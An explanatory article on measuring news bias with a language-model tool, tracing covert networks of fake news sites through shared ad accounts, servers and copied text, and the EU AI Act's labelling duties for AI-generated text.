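The *Media Bias Detector* measures slant across many articles from ten mainstream publishers. It uses a language model to label each article's subject, tone and leaning towards Democrats or Republicans. Users can compare, for example, how often two publishers write about inflation and about wages, or see whether a publisher that is neutral overall leans to one side on immigration. Its developers argue that nobody has a true, unbiased version of the news to measure against, so the tool compares publishers with one another and over time.

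People check the model's labels by reading its answer and deciding whether it is reasonable, so they might accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves. The researchers chose this method because people who label articles independently often disagree, so there may be no single correct answer to check against.

A tool that compares news outlets' coverage might show that a suspicious new site writes about crime three times as often as other local papers and nearly always blames the same party. An honest partisan paper could produce the same results.

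### Finding who is behind a site

Evidence of concealment mostly comes from outside the text. Every website has an IP address and a domain registration date, and its source code may include the account number it uses to sell advertising or count visitors. If two supposedly unrelated news sites use the same advertising account, the same person or company probably collects the money. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, because hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on one server.

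Investigators can combine such clues with Bayes' rule:

odds after the clue = odds before × (how common the clue is within the network / how common it is elsewhere)

Suppose one site in 50 belongs to a known network, so the odds that a given site belongs to it are 1 to 49. If a certain server is 100 times more common among the network's sites than among others, the odds for a site that uses it rise to 100 to 49, a probability of 67 percent. If the site also repeats long passages from the network's articles, and this is 20 times more common within the network, the probability rises to 98 percent. These figures are invented, and combining the two clues this way is valid only if they are independent. They may not be, since two small papers could innocently share both a server and text because they buy their websites and articles from the same supplier.

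Honest publishers often repeat text too, as the Danish papers do when they print the same agency stories, so investigators have to find out where the text came from and whether the site credits the source. The International Burke Institute published its copies under other people's names, which is much stronger evidence of deception than the repetition.

The behaviour of accounts can show coordination that no single article reveals. A group of sites and accounts could by coincidence spread a false story that first appeared on a throwaway account, but this becomes hard to explain innocently when the same group does it in dozens of campaigns.

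Companies such as OpenAI hold the best evidence of this kind because they could see the operators' drafts and reports to superiors. Outside researchers see only what is published and usually can't check a company's findings.

Even good evidence that sites share an operator does not prove that the operator is hiding the connection. Many honest local papers belong to chains that share an owner, website design and advertising system, and they disclose this to readers. Investigators therefore have to compare their findings with the information each site publishes about itself. They may also establish that a group of sites are connected without learning who runs them, as happened with the false local papers that promoted mostly Democratic candidates.

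### What publishers in the EU have to disclose

The EU's AI Act tries to make some detection unnecessary by requiring companies to disclose their use of AI. It gives separate duties to the providers of AI systems and to those who publish the output. Providers must add a machine-readable mark to generated text. This rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A provider that breaks the rule now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

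Publishers have also had to label generated text on matters of public interest since August 2, and for them there was no grace period. The July text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interprets public interest broadly enough to include a newspaper's AI-generated summary of its own reporter's article about a town council decision. Readers must be able to see the label without special software, so the provider's watermark is not a substitute. The Commission has since adopted the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

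The exception remains in place for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Editing by a second AI system does not count as review, even if a person then corrects the grammar. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. A human-written article that a model translates is exempt if someone reviews the translation.

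The lack of a label isn't evidence that a person wrote an article. A partisan newspaper could generate every article from an outlet profile and publish them all without labels, provided its editors really check them. The exception to labeling depends on this review and on who takes responsibility for the articles, not on whether the coverage is balanced.

The labelling duty also covers publishers outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to read their generated text, as the operators of a fake French newspaper do. Those operators could not qualify for the exception by inventing an editor, because a real person or organisation must hold legal responsibility. Hosting companies and social media platforms that only pass the text on have no duty to label it. The authorities therefore have to identify the operator before they can enforce the rule, and even that may not be enough to stop the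 operation. Storm-1516 carried on after the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, eight months before the labelling duty took effect.
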